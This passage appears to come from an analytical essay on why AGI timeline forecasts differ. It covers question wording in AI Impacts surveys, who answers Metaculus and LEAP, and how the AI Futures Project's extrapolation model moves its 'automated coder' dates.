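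The poll is small, and its answers are a little odd. Two thirds of the researchers thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, but 52.4% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed both.

However, across the larger sources, forecasts with stricter definitions don't have later dates. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out, yet its date is about 15 years earlier than LEAP's overall median. The superintelligence question on Metaculus is stricter still, because it requires an AI to match the best humans at everything from surgery to sport. Its median, 28.1 months after weak AGI, puts superintelligence between early 2030 and early 2032. Such an AI would easily meet LEAP's standard of performance, but its forecast date is 25 years before LEAP's.

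LEAP's cost limit and majority vote could explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to cause a 25-year delay once a superintelligence exists. The small group who answered the superintelligence question probably expect faster progress than most, so the choice of forecasters is a likelier explanation than the definition.

### How much the wording explains

AI Impacts has in effect tested how wording affects forecasts. It asked some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two dates have been decades apart every time, even though they should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

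| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 (latest) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the "tasks" question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The "occupations" question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

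Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot. His evidence is that the 2022 researchers gave dates several years away for things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

The form of the question also changes the date. Grace and colleagues gave half of their 2023 respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years. They gave the others fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and asked for probabilities. For "every task", the first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Respondents were assigned at random, so the form of the question caused the 17-year difference, which is almost as large as the gap between the headline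 dates from Metaculus and LEAP.

A survey's dates also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers first fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement. For example, if someone gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, none of her answers reaches 50%. Researchers therefore use the fitted curve to estimate when she would consider the milestone more likely than not, and a different type of curve would give a different date.

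LEAP's question shares features with the wording that produced the later dates. The phrase "every primarily non-physical occupation" can lead panelists to look for the one job AI can't do. The strong AGI question lists specific tests, which may draw attention to how many AI has nearly passed. Nobody has put both questions to the same people, so the size of this effect is unknown, but AI Impacts' results make a difference of ten years or more quite possible.

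### How much depends on who answers

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out at Anthropic, compared the expectations of the company's staff with those of US adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

Anthropic's staff see new models early, so they may know more. They may also have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress, or have an interest in believing in it. Their experience with AI differs too. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut some task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of other US users. Much of the staff's work is presumably programming, which AI does well, so they could easily overestimate how soon AI will do other people's jobs.

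AI researchers are similarly divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies.

The forecasts come from different groups of people. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues, and 10% responded. Portfolio notes that this sample probably under-represents the leading companies, which now publish less in those venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers attract people who are optimistic about their field. Metaculus users choose their own questions, and nobody corrects for the kind of person who chooses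 AGI questions.

LEAP adjusts for some of these imbalances, and the adjustments barely changed its main results. Its superforecasters also gave an AGI date only three years earlier than its experts did. So the gap between LEAP and Metaculus isn't simply a difference between academics and skilled forecasters.

### Dates from a model

The AI Futures Project extrapolates trends in data to calculate when AI will reach a milestone. Its main milestone has been the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. By August, their dates were slightly earlier still.

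The model originally relied on METR's measurements of task length, but nobody knows how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other routes to a date. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding speed-up, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means AI is no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

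months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up today − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates give 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows how much the date depends on his judgement.

| Estimate changed | Where the other value comes from | Automated coder |
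|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | Anthropic staff's own estimates | Sep 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | The low end of a METR study | Apr 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | Anthropic staff's estimates, adjusted for one unusually strong model | Nov 2027 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 | The full model's median | Sep 2028 |

Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own study underestimated the help, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A reasonable person could choose almost any value between the two estimates, and that choice would move the forecast date by up to two and a half years.

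The other routes also depend on judgement. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead's result from the model was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he published 60% because 70% felt too confident to him.

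Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three routes gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

In November, they turned to a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. After METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the new update's six authors all concluded that this AI would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his median had been about 2030. Zvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

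People can see why a model's dates change. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, in large part because its creators expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's November estimate concerned that assumption, so anyone could see which part of the model it affected. By contrast, nobody could say which belief had changed when the Metaculus median for strong AGI moved two years earlier between July and October 2026.

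A crowd's forecast has the advantage of not depending on any single assumption. By contrast, one METR report, with key evidence missing from the public version, helped move all six authors' forecasts into 2027. A large crowd also includes people who don't believe the trends will continue, or who think they measure the wrong thing. If Naam is right that AI does much worse on ordinary, messy work than on tests, the model's speed-up and task-length inputs based on tidy tasks could all be too high at once, and varying them within their usual ranges would not reveal the error.

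### Where people really disagree about AI

Some of the gap would remain even if everyone answered one well-written question on the same day. LEAP's experts did so in 2025, when they forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040. According to the review of forecasting methods, a quarter of them gave it an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%.

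For AGI, the largest disagreement seems to be about what happens after AI masters software. LEAP's median expert is not especially sceptical about programming, but expects the panel to recognise AGI about two decades after AI can handle eight-hour software tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and see a substantial chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow by the end of that year.

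Their interval is short because they expect AI systems that can do AI research to build better ones. People who publish in AI take this idea seriously but don't count on it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them about an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10% two years after machines could do every task, and 60% after thirty years.

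People seem to disagree less about some of the consequences. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and other US workers. The two groups differ mainly in how much they think AI will be able to do.
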